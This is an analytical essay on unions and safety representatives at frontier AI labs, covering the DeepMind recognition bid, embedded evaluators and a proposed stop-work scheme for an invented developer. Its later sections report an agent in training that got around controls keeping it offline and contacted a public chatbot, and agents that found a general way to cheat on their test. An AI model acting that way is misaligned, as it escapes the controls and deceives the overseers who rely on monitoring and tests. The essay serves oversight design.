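British staff have chosen the formal route that Alexander advises Americans to skip. If they succeed, theirs will be the first recognised union at a frontier AI lab.

Two unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), had already tried to win recognition across Google's British business. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cited the 2023 layoffs, repeated reorganisations and the company's grievance procedures as reasons. It was an ordinary workplace campaign, and Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked only for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. The Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides whether an employer must recognise a union, lists an application from the two unions concerning Google UK in its *CAC Outcome* (2025). Google still had no recognised union in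 Britain in May 2026, according to Nolan.

The DeepMind drive began with a different complaint. In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and more than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. A DeepMind developer told The National that the company had ignored two earlier petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and had answered questions at staff meetings with lines written by its communications team.

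In early May the CWU's members at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition. Staff outside the union had no vote, and the union did not announce how many members voted, so the result was a weak guide to what the whole office wanted. The unions, acting on behalf of about 1,000 staff in London, then gave Google ten working days to recognise them or agree to mediated talks. The staff behind the bid wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries, restore the old pledge, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Some also discussed "research strikes", which Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* describes as avoiding work likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly.

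Google rejected the request in a letter of 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-funded conciliation service (CWU, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). This opened a window of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, before the unions could ask the committee to impose recognition (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

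The talks revealed that the staff wanted more than the law could give them. If the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the employer only has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, unless it agrees to discuss more. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that business strategy and corporate governance would be outside the bargaining. None of the staff's four demands concerns pay, hours or holidays. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind was still relying on this argument in December.

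Staff could still put pressure on Google by striking, but British law protects a strike only if it is mainly about employment matters such as terms and conditions or the allocation of work. A strike to cancel the Pentagon contract might well count as political. A strike for a clause letting individuals refuse military work would have a stronger claim to protection, because the clause would be a term of their employment. The clause would not make Google end a contract, though it could make one harder to staff.

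The unions applied to the committee on 12 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) summarises a report by the magazine WIRED, which had seen the application. The CWU's John Chadfield said management had sent the matter to its personnel staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to both staff who wanted a union and those who didn't.

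Other unions are also interested in Google. Since 30 October British unions have had a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit, and employers that keep refusing can face fines of up to £500,000. Three days later Google agreed to let the union Prospect meet the company's 7,000 or more British staff at its offices and online (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Prospect also hopes to win recognition and a say in how Google introduces AI. The committee generally cannot accept a union's application for recognition if the employer already recognises another independent union for the same group of staff. Woolfson and Beck thought offshore employers had chosen their unions partly to keep out a rival. Nothing suggests that Google plans to do this, and access is a long way from recognition, but the rule gives any employer in Google's position some choice over which union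 it recognises.

The Central Arbitration Committee first decides whether to accept a union's application, and its *CAC Annual Report 2024 25* shows that it accepts most of them. It then asks the two sides to agree on which staff the union would represent. This group, called the bargaining unit, determines who can vote. Unlike American law, British law does not exclude managers from recognition, though a unit may leave them out. In an application for an Apple shop in Cambridge, the CWU proposed a unit of permanent staff without managers. The committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) shows that this case began in May 2025 and ended in June 2026 with a ruling that the union was not entitled to recognition. DeepMind's staff could therefore face a long wait.

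The unions expect a ballot in the coming months, which they would win if more people voted for recognition than against it. Under the older rule, at least 40% of the unit also had to vote in favour. Steinhorn puts the unit at 1,200 people, slightly more than earlier reports did. The organisers hope that more than half will vote, which would make it harder for Google to dismiss a win as the view of a minority. The ballot had not taken place by the start of December.

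### What recognition would mean for safety representatives

If the unions win recognition at Google, they could also appoint safety representatives, and Google could not refuse. The 1977 regulations allow this even if a recognised union's bargaining rights cover only pay, hours and holidays. The representatives would have the same powers as other union safety representatives on land.

Safety representatives' functions, however, concern the health and safety of employees at work. A representative at DeepMind could take up exhaustion before a product launch, or the effect on testers of reading disturbing material all day. The regulations would not help them to ask whether a new model could teach someone to make a weapon. This gap is odd because representatives help to check that employers meet their duty under the 1974 Act, and that duty extends to the public.

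Representatives might get a little further through consultation. Employers must consult them on how new technology will affect employees' health and safety, so they could ask about an AI model that controls robots in a laboratory where people work. Their right to documents would help less, because it covers documents that health and safety law requires the employer to keep, and the law does not require labs to write safety cases for models, as it does for offshore platforms.

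### Influence without a union

Most AI staff who have influenced their companies have done so without a union. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,000 people eventually backed, according to Curi. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay with a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He promised to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the Indian news agency ANI reported. The letter may have contributed to these commitments, but the summer's security incidents gave both men other reasons to act.

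Unlike most resignations, Coxon's led several of his former colleagues to publicly endorse his concerns while still working at Anthropic. A company can easily describe one departing employee as disgruntled, but it has more trouble saying that about current employees, who still have access to the work they are worried about.

Staff have also begun to form more lasting organisations. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff supports employees who want to organise and is exploring what form an organisation could take. Unlike a recognised union or an elected representative, it has no legal right to information or a meeting with management. But it can include people from several companies, and anyone can take part without waiting for a ballot.

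OpenAI employees told Curi that they had helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards working with legislators. It backed a bill in Illinois on transparency and, at the last minute, one in California on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. But OpenAI's spokesperson said that, while the company welcomed internal debate, its policy was ultimately driven by what it saw in its own technology and how quickly that was advancing.

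Both explanations may be partly true, and the public record is not enough to separate them. Executives were also responding to security incidents and political hostility towards AI. People close to the companies told Curi that some executives had decided to shape regulation because they thought it was coming anyway. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which is evidence that people outside the company believed the researchers had power, although the source may have had reasons to exaggerate it.

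Staff have had less success when they opposed a decision management had already made. In November 2026 Google announced that from 2027 it would block schools from using its search engine if they turned off its Gemini AI tools. Mother Jones' *Google workers tell their employer not to punish schools* (2026) reports that hundreds of its workers objected in a petition from the Alphabet Workers Union, which has more than 1,000 members. An engineer in Google's education department said that most workers had not known about the decision before the public did. Google's leaders acknowledged the petition but had not answered its specific demands.

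## Whether the reasons for safety representatives hold for AI staff

AI researchers have sometimes changed their companies' decisions without any formal role. The case for giving them one like that of an offshore safety representative has four premises:

1. Staff see dangers that managers and regulators miss.
2. Staff lean further towards safety than management does.
3. What staff know reaches a decision more reliably when they have a legal right to raise it than when they depend on goodwill.
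4. Staff can speak for the people outside the company who bear the risk.

The last premise matters a great deal at an AI company, where it is also the hardest to defend. It hardly matters on an oil platform, because the crew bear most of the risk themselves.

Few people have proposed safety representatives, stop-work authority or staff seats on safety bodies for AI companies. The nearest proposal may be an open letter in which Amazon Employees for Climate Justice demand working groups of non-managers with "significant ownership" over whether and how their parts of Amazon use AI, and over AI-related layoffs. These groups would deal with AI as a tool at work, not with the dangers of a model. Most other proposals are for unions, but many of the arguments for and against unions in online debates about AI safety also apply to representatives.

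### What staff see

Offshore workers notice hazards because they work next to them, while managers ashore rely on reports and inspectors visit only occasionally. AI company employees are similarly present while a model is still in training. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere it is used. Apollo tests models for a living and wants earlier access, but its point about timing is sound, and it applies even more to employees than to evaluators.

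Senior managers may not know what their staff know. AI companies have published plans for managing catastrophic risks, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that the people who carry out such a plan know far more about it than the board, top managers or other employees. The paper also cites earlier auditing research, which found that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not shared with upper management.

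The same gap between employees counts against the premise. An engineer who works on billing may know no more about an unreleased model than a journalist does, because AI companies guard details of their models even from many of their own employees. Offshore representatives face less of this problem because they may inspect any part of the installation. Secrecy between teams is a reason to give AI representatives a similar right to ask questions across the company. But a company would worry about leaks, and a representative who could see every team's work would be an obvious suspect after any leak.

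Staff may also struggle to see what AI agents are doing. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Employees have more time but the same volume of records to review. They are better placed to notice that a manager has shortened a test or that nobody is reading a monitor's alerts.

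### Which way staff lean

A platform worker wants to avoid an explosion because it could kill them. Supporters of unions at AI companies make a comparable argument about money: executives collect most of the profit from success, while everyone shares the harm from a disaster. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, covered by The Spokesman-Review, states that AI companies have "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight.

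Staff own shares too, but usually far fewer. Suppose that delaying a model for extra tests would reduce the value of the company by a fraction s, and that it would reduce the chance of a disaster by r. A person who holds shares worth V, and who would suffer harm L in the disaster, gains from the delay if

r × L > s × V

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the delay costs 5% of the company's value. A researcher with $4 million of shares would lose $200,000, a founder with $1 billion would lose $50 million, and a member of the public with no shares would lose nothing. If the researcher and the founder put the same value on their lives, the delay would have to reduce the risk 250 times as much to be worthwhile for the founder as for the researcher. By this measure, researchers' interests are much closer to the public's than to the founder's. But losing $200,000 may hurt a researcher with a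 mortgage more than losing $50 million hurts a billionaire, and the calculation leaves this out because it counts every dollar equally.

The behaviour of staff is less encouraging. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Staff may have signed for reasons other than safety, such as loyalty, concern for their shares or anger at how the board had acted. But several of the people most worried about safety, including Daniel Kokotajlo, apparently did not sign. By May 2024, eight employees known for such worries had left, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks. An election at OpenAI that winter would probably not have produced a representative willing to challenge Altman, and the departures would have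 made one even less likely.

Opinion among staff seems to have moved since then. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, August 2026) reported that OpenAI employees' political donations had diverged from their leaders' and resembled those of Anthropic's staff. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is weaker evidence of a split between staff and management. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, lists OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer among its signatories, and Anthropic said its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. The letter shows that many staff were worried, but not that they were more worried than their managers. One participant in the online debates thought, based on a few conversations with employees of major labs, that staff were on the whole less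 concerned than management.

Researchers also disagree about the size of the danger. Everyone on an offshore platform accepts that escaping gas can explode, but two AI researchers may disagree about whether the same test result is a warning at all. A representative they both elect cannot speak for both on whether to stop a training run. They might still agree that the company should finish the tests it promised, and a representative can press for that without settling how likely a catastrophe is.

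Belief in the company's mission can lead staff to see safety as a reason to continue work. An AI researcher who thinks their own lab is the most careful may sincerely believe that a delay would make everyone less safe, because a more reckless lab would take the lead. The same argument does not apply to an oil company, because shutting down one of its platforms does not make its competitors' platforms more dangerous. Homewood and colleagues point out that some AI companies define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released, which makes the argument part of official policy.

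No representative can remove this pressure from inside one company. Companies might reduce it by cooperating. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Lehane saw no need for an antitrust exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, said the same day that he would be "deeply suspicious" of a request for one.

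Staff campaigns raise a further doubt, because the best organised one, at Google DeepMind, is about military contracts. A representative elected on that issue might have little interest in whether a model could escape its developer's control. But the campaigners have taken risks at work for the sake of strangers abroad, which few people do. The evidence suggests that many AI staff would accept more caution than their executives would, but that a vote of the whole staff would not reliably elect one of those staff.

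### Rights and goodwill

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) promised to protect staff from retaliation if they raised concerns in good faith, and told managers to take concerns seriously and pass them on promptly. In October the company dismissed the three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote in a post that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

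According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders replied that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Even if OpenAI is right, the episode shows the limit of a company policy, because the company that made the promise also decided whether it had kept it.

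Promises about resources also depend on goodwill. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Transformer reports that Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that it was "struggling for compute". OpenAI then closed the team. A representative with a right to see how the company divided its computing power could have shown the board the figures while the team still existed. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* lists how a company divides its computing power among the information that organised staff could demand.

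The main counterargument is that staff goodwill matters more in an AI company than on an oil platform. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on the world's most pressing problems, thinks that many people in these companies want to do the right thing, and that executives fear losing staff who conclude that they are working for the bad guys. Curi reports that researchers also complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. A legal right to be consulted every three months looks weak by comparison. Offshore, companies often told representatives about decisions after making them, and an AI company could do the same, then tell the public that it had consulted its staff.

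But researchers can use this informal power only on plans they have heard about. Anthropic circulated a draft federal law on AI privately. As Wiblin describes it, only the Commerce Secretary could seek to halt a model's training, and would have to prove an imminent risk to a single federal court. Each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or undergo independent evaluation. Wiblin grants that Anthropic had reason to fear giving the Trump administration wide discretion, but says that circulating the draft privately made it very hard for employees to object. After the draft leaked and people criticised it, Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of it. Offshore representatives have no say over lobbying either, though Norway's unions see draft rules before the public does.

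Staff could try to create a power to stop work without a law granting it. One idea from online debates is a shared contract in which employees promise to resign if their company crosses certain lines. A neutral organisation would hold the signatures and tell the company only how many people had signed. This would make the threat more believable than separate promises, which people can quietly revise.

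A pledge by staff to resign together if the company crossed certain lines would be hard to draft. The lines would have to be serious enough that people would give up millions of dollars of shares, but early enough for a mass resignation to matter. The company could look for ways to get the same result without crossing them. A person can also resign from the company only once, whereas a legal right to halt work lets an objector stay in the job, which is a strong argument for giving staff that right.

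### Speaking for people outside

An offshore safety representative mostly speaks for the people who voted, who live on the same platform. Even so, what is good for workers may not be good for the neighbours. Unionised American plants, for example, treated less of their toxic waste on site.

The best argument for letting AI staff speak for the public is that hardly anyone else knows enough to do it. After the dismissals at OpenAI, Shaunna Thomas, who runs a political action committee that campaigns on AI, called insiders "a crucial factor in keeping the rest of us safe" while regulation is unclear, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. AI staff also share the public's interest in avoiding a worldwide catastrophe, because they would suffer in one too.

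However, the public did not choose AI staff to represent it. A thousand engineers in London or San Francisco may hold views that most voters reject. For example, staff have campaigned against military use of AI, but many voters may want their own army to have the best AI. Critics of AI unions add that unions of police officers, dockers and fossil fuel workers have often wanted things that were bad for other people. AI staff also have a financial interest in their industry's growth, at least until their shares vest.

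These objections are much stronger against a veto than against a right to be heard. Someone who tells a regulator that the company skipped a test decides nothing on the public's behalf, and so needs no mandate, just as a witness in court needs none. A representative who could block a model permanently would be deciding for everyone. A short halt is somewhere between the two, and it is easiest to justify if it lasts only until somebody with a mandate can decide. Norwegian safety delegates halt work on these terms. Wiblin objects that Anthropic's draft would leave a decision about all our lives to a handful of people, and the same objection could be made to leaving it to a handful of employees.

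### Evaluators inside the companies

Third-party evaluators placed inside a company are the most serious alternative to representatives. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised them in September 2026 but have delivered rather different things.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff have desks, company laptops and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's staff may share most information with them, but not customer data, privileged legal communications or the design of models, which the company fears could leak because METR also works for competitors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require cuts only in categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly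 if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives evaluators, and METR is the only organisation at the highest. Those at the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, after Altman had promised "employee-like access". METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether the company's tests catch deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*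 (2026) explains that the team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and that Apollo may publicly describe the limits on its work.

The limits on contact with staff are strict. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. The report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also says that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantial conversation. An offshore worker in the European Union can write to the regulator in confidence, but an OpenAI employee would find it hard to approach Apollo without the company knowing.

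A rule on publication limits what employees' accounts can achieve. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved engineer says that a team switched off a monitor the week before a launch. If Apollo cannot find the records and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this affects its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of published reports, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

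OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects the arrangements to deepen, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but he does not think they meet Altman's pledge.

Evaluators satisfy some of the premises better than representatives do. Anthropic requires them to hold no shares in the company, which addresses the doubt about equity. They can compare several labs, and they have the time and skill to test a model properly, whereas a representative has an ordinary job to do. They could replace representatives altogether on technical questions about whether a model is dangerous.

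Outside reviews cannot replace representatives as a way to find out what worries the staff. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and Homewood and colleagues list employee self-censorship as one risk of outside reviews. A representative could tell evaluators which teams to visit without naming who had complained. Homewood and colleagues also suggest letting employees read lightly edited versions of a reviewer's report under a confidentiality agreement. Representatives would be well suited to read these reports, because they could judge whether the company had shown the reviewer everything relevant.

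Evaluators pose a security risk that representatives mostly do not, because a company has to let new people in. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also note that reviews can improve security by finding weaknesses. Evaluators depend on contracts rather than law for their position, so a company can narrow the terms when a contract is renewed.

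### Whistleblowers, journalists and inspectors

The table compares representatives and the alternatives on the four premises.

| Arrangement | What they can see | Which way they lean | What backs them | Claim to speak for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety representatives | What colleagues tell them, plus whatever the law lets them inspect | Mixed, because they own shares but would suffer in a disaster | Law, if a legislature passes one | Weak, since only staff elect them |
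| Evaluators inside the company | What the contract allows | Towards safety, though they need the company to let them in | A contract and the right to publish | Weak |
| Whistleblower law alone | What one person happens to know | Depends on the person | Compensation after retaliation | Weak |
| Journalists and campaigners | What people leak or publish | Towards exposing the company | Publicity | Some, but nobody elects them |
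| Government inspectors | What they ask for and what others report | Depends on the government | Law, sometimes with power to stop work | Strong in a democracy |

Whistleblower law complements safety representatives but does not replace them, partly because individual whistleblowers are easy to identify. Alexander warns that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, on the theory that someone agonising over it will read it repeatedly. Employees who complain internally before going outside are also easy to identify, so acting responsibly by telling a manager first puts them in more danger later. A representative can raise a complaint without revealing who made it, because it could have come from any of the people who elected the representative.

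Journalists and campaigners are quicker than any formal body. Wiblin argues that events in AI now move too fast to wait for legislation, and that publicity has achieved a lot with modest effort. After OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, promised to demand transparency from the company. But journalists depend on people inside the companies, and a news story about OpenAI's Astra model led to the leak investigation that ended in the dismissals. Publicity also works best on stories that outsiders understand, such as a sacking or an arms contract. Few readers will follow a dispute about how a company monitors a training run. Journalists are most useful to a representative as a last resort, because a company has more reason to answer a warning if ignoring it could lead to a news story.

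Only inspectors have both legal power and a mandate from the public, so they could replace representatives more fully than any other arrangement. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the officials regulators place permanently inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Officials with such access to AI companies would need representatives less. So far, American authorities have mostly acted after incidents. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

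Norway's strong inspectors and strong safety delegates make each other more useful. The country's Auditor General found that the regulator had failed to detect serious problems, so even inspectors with full powers need people on site to tell them where to look. Delegates need inspectors to rule on disputed halts. If an AI company's staff halted a training run today, no official would be responsible for deciding whether it should resume, so the company would decide.

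## How a safety representative scheme could run in one AI company

An AI company could settle in advance who decides whether a halted training run resumes. The scheme described here is for an invented developer, Larkfield, which has 2,000 employees and 400 contractors. Most of it follows Britain's offshore regulations, with Norwegian rules where the British ones are weak. Larkfield adopts the scheme by contract because no law requires it, so later managers could let it lapse.

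### Choosing the representatives

A constituency on a British offshore platform may have no more than 40 people. The same limit would give Larkfield at least 60 representatives, too many to trust with unreleased test results, so it has 24, most of them from the groups closest to the models.

| Group | People | Representatives | People per representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who train models | 700 | 7 | 100 |
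| Employees who test models or work on safety and security | 300 | 6 | 50 |
| Contractors who test models or write training material | 250 | 5 | 50 |
| Engineers who run the computers, including 50 contractors | 450 | 3 | 150 |
| Everyone else, including 100 contractors | 700 | 3 | 233 |

Contractors who test models vote separately, because the 300 employees who do similar work could otherwise outvote them. Their representatives serve for one year, while other representatives serve for two, because many of the contractors have short contracts. Larkfield may not ask an agency to withdraw a representative unless an independent panel agrees, which prevents it from using the offshore practice of "not required back".

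An outside firm runs the secret ballot. Team leaders may vote but not stand, so that nobody has to take a complaint about a manager to that manager. But this rule excludes many senior researchers, who would understand the test results best. Candidates state roughly how much of their pay is in Larkfield shares, and voters can decide whether that matters.

Each representative gets one paid day a week for the role and ten days of training in the first year. The weekly days add up to 4.8 full-time jobs, or 0.2% of the workforce. If the average person costs Larkfield $500,000 a year, those days cost $2.4 million a year. Larkfield also pays agencies to cover for contractors on those days, and managers leave the work out of annual appraisals.

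### What they can see and change

Representatives can read the results of every test for dangerous abilities or behaviour within two working days of its end. They can also read the incident log, which lists each serious alert from the systems that monitor the models, who looked into it, whether they stopped the activity or let it continue, and why. The Decoder reported that METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. In Larkfield's log, representatives most need to see the decisions to continue, since a stoppage is usually obvious to everyone.

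Any representative may also send a team a written question, and the team must answer within five working days. If the team refuses because the answer is secret, a member of the panel reads the material and decides.

The company's safety framework explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

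Larkfield must show its representatives any change to the framework 20 working days before adopting it. It answers their objections in writing and publishes both the objections and the answers with the new version. British offshore companies only have to summarise how they consulted. Larkfield can still weaken its framework, but anyone can see which staff representatives objected and why.

The 24 representatives elect six of themselves to a safety committee, which also has six managers, including the heads of training and security. The committee meets monthly, because a training run can begin and end between quarterly meetings. It can order Larkfield to finish a test it promised in the framework, or to keep monitoring switched on, but it has no say over which models Larkfield builds. If the vote is tied, the panel decides.

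The company and the representatives jointly choose the panel's nine members for three-year terms. None of them may own Larkfield shares, and Larkfield pays their fees in advance so that it cannot withhold payment after an unwelcome ruling. One member is always on call. The panel decides narrow questions, such as whether a warning sign was present and whether the company has dealt with it. A public inspector would be better, but no government has given one this job.

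### Stopping a run, a test or a release

Larkfield has separate stop rules for training runs, tests and releases, because stopping each one costs a very different amount.

| | Training run | Test with internet access | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop it | Any two representatives | Anyone working on the test, or one representative | Four of the six representatives on the committee |
| Sign | A severe alert that nobody has shown to be false within 30 minutes, or monitoring that is off | A model contacts a system it has no permission to use, or agents that should be separate exchange messages | A promised test is missing, or the model did worse than its predecessor on a safety test and nobody has justified the release in writing |
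| What stops | Training, and the model's use of tools | The test and its network connection | The launch |
| Maximum time | 24 hours | 12 hours | 120 hours |
| Cost of a false stop | $2.4 million | $48,000 | Up to $25 million |

The stop ends when the panel member on call rules or the time runs out. The member may extend it once for the same length. Stops in Norway do not expire, but Norway has a state regulator that must respond, and Larkfield's managers would probably not accept an indefinite halt that depended on a private panel. A test counts as having internet access if the agents could reach the internet through any other service, even if the testers meant them to work offline.

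The costs are based on simple assumptions. The training run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $4.8 million a day, and half of the chips can do other work in the meantime. The test uses 2,000 chips for 12 hours. The new model would bring in $5 million a day, though some customers would buy it five days later instead.

Let C be the cost of the stop, H the harm from a serious incident, p the chance that the danger is real, and e the chance that stopping prevents the harm. The stop is worth it if

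p × e × H > C

If H is $500 million and e is one half, stopping the training run makes sense when the chance of real danger is above about one in 100. The threshold is about one in 5,000 for interrupting the test and one in ten for delaying the release. Almost any suspicious sign therefore justifies interrupting a test, so anyone working on it may do so. Delaying a release requires four representatives and a sign that others can check. A catastrophe would cost far more than $500 million, which would lower all three thresholds.

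One false stop of a training run every three months would use up about 1% of a year's training time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that a few mistaken stops would be small compared with what a careful company already devotes to safety.

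Anyone who calls a stop in good faith faces no penalty if they are wrong, and the log records false stops without names. The panel can suspend a representative's power to stop work if they use it as a bargaining tool, for example in a pay dispute.

Staff will probably use this power only if the conditions that matter offshore also hold at Larkfield: a visible sign, an agreed threshold, an easy restart, protection from blame and a quick ruling. Nobody can spot agents misbehaving among thousands of records, so the sign has to come from automatic monitoring. If monitoring is off, that is also a reason to stop. To make restarting easy, Larkfield has to save copies of the model regularly during training. It should also save the state of its tests, because staff will be less willing to interrupt a test that has to restart from the beginning.

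Larkfield's threshold for a training run copies a rule that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. OpenAI's most severe monitoring alerts page safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to OpenAI, the paged staff make the decision, and fully automatic shutdown is a goal. Fortune (2026), however, described the pause as automatic, and also reported that Anthropic had built a similar tool.

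An incident on 20 September showed that a company with such a rule can still be slow. An agent in training got around the controls meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI may not have classed the alert as one of the most severe. If it did, two Larkfield representatives could have stopped the run about two hours earlier, provided they also received the alert.

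Larkfield therefore keeps two representatives on call at all hours. Shared among 24 people, this comes to 14 hours a week each, and the London office covers the Californian night. The test stays off while the panel decides, which may take most of a day. That would be too slow if the agents kept running. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents found a general way to cheat on their test within four hours of starting to communicate.

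### Roles that companies already have

Larkfield's managers might say that AI companies already stop their own work when they need to, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did. On 7 August OpenAI delayed its Astra model because of its hacking abilities, which Axios thought might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped all training, testing and tool use by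 its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

These pauses show that a company can halt expensive work and survive. They are weaker evidence that a company will pause before something goes wrong, because most followed an incident. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that what matters is giving safety work enough time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will give it that time.

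OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI, the group assesses what models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Elected representatives would struggle to match the advisory group's technical skill and access, but the group only makes recommendations, and its members are leaders appointed by the company.

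Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must make sure the company follows its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, the officer and the chief executive together approved decisions to train and release powerful models, and the officer received staff reports that the company was breaking the policy. This is more power than Larkfield's representatives have. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero. But in October 2024 the post went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, who presumably had a great deal to gain from the models he was approving.

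An elected representative would add someone management can't replace, who has no part in launch decisions and can take a disagreement to people outside the company. Suppose a company's safety group recommends delaying a model and the chief executive overrules it. The group has done its job, and its members may think they have no right to do more. At Larkfield, the recommendation and the decision both appear in the log, and the committee's representatives can ask the panel to check whether the written justification exists.

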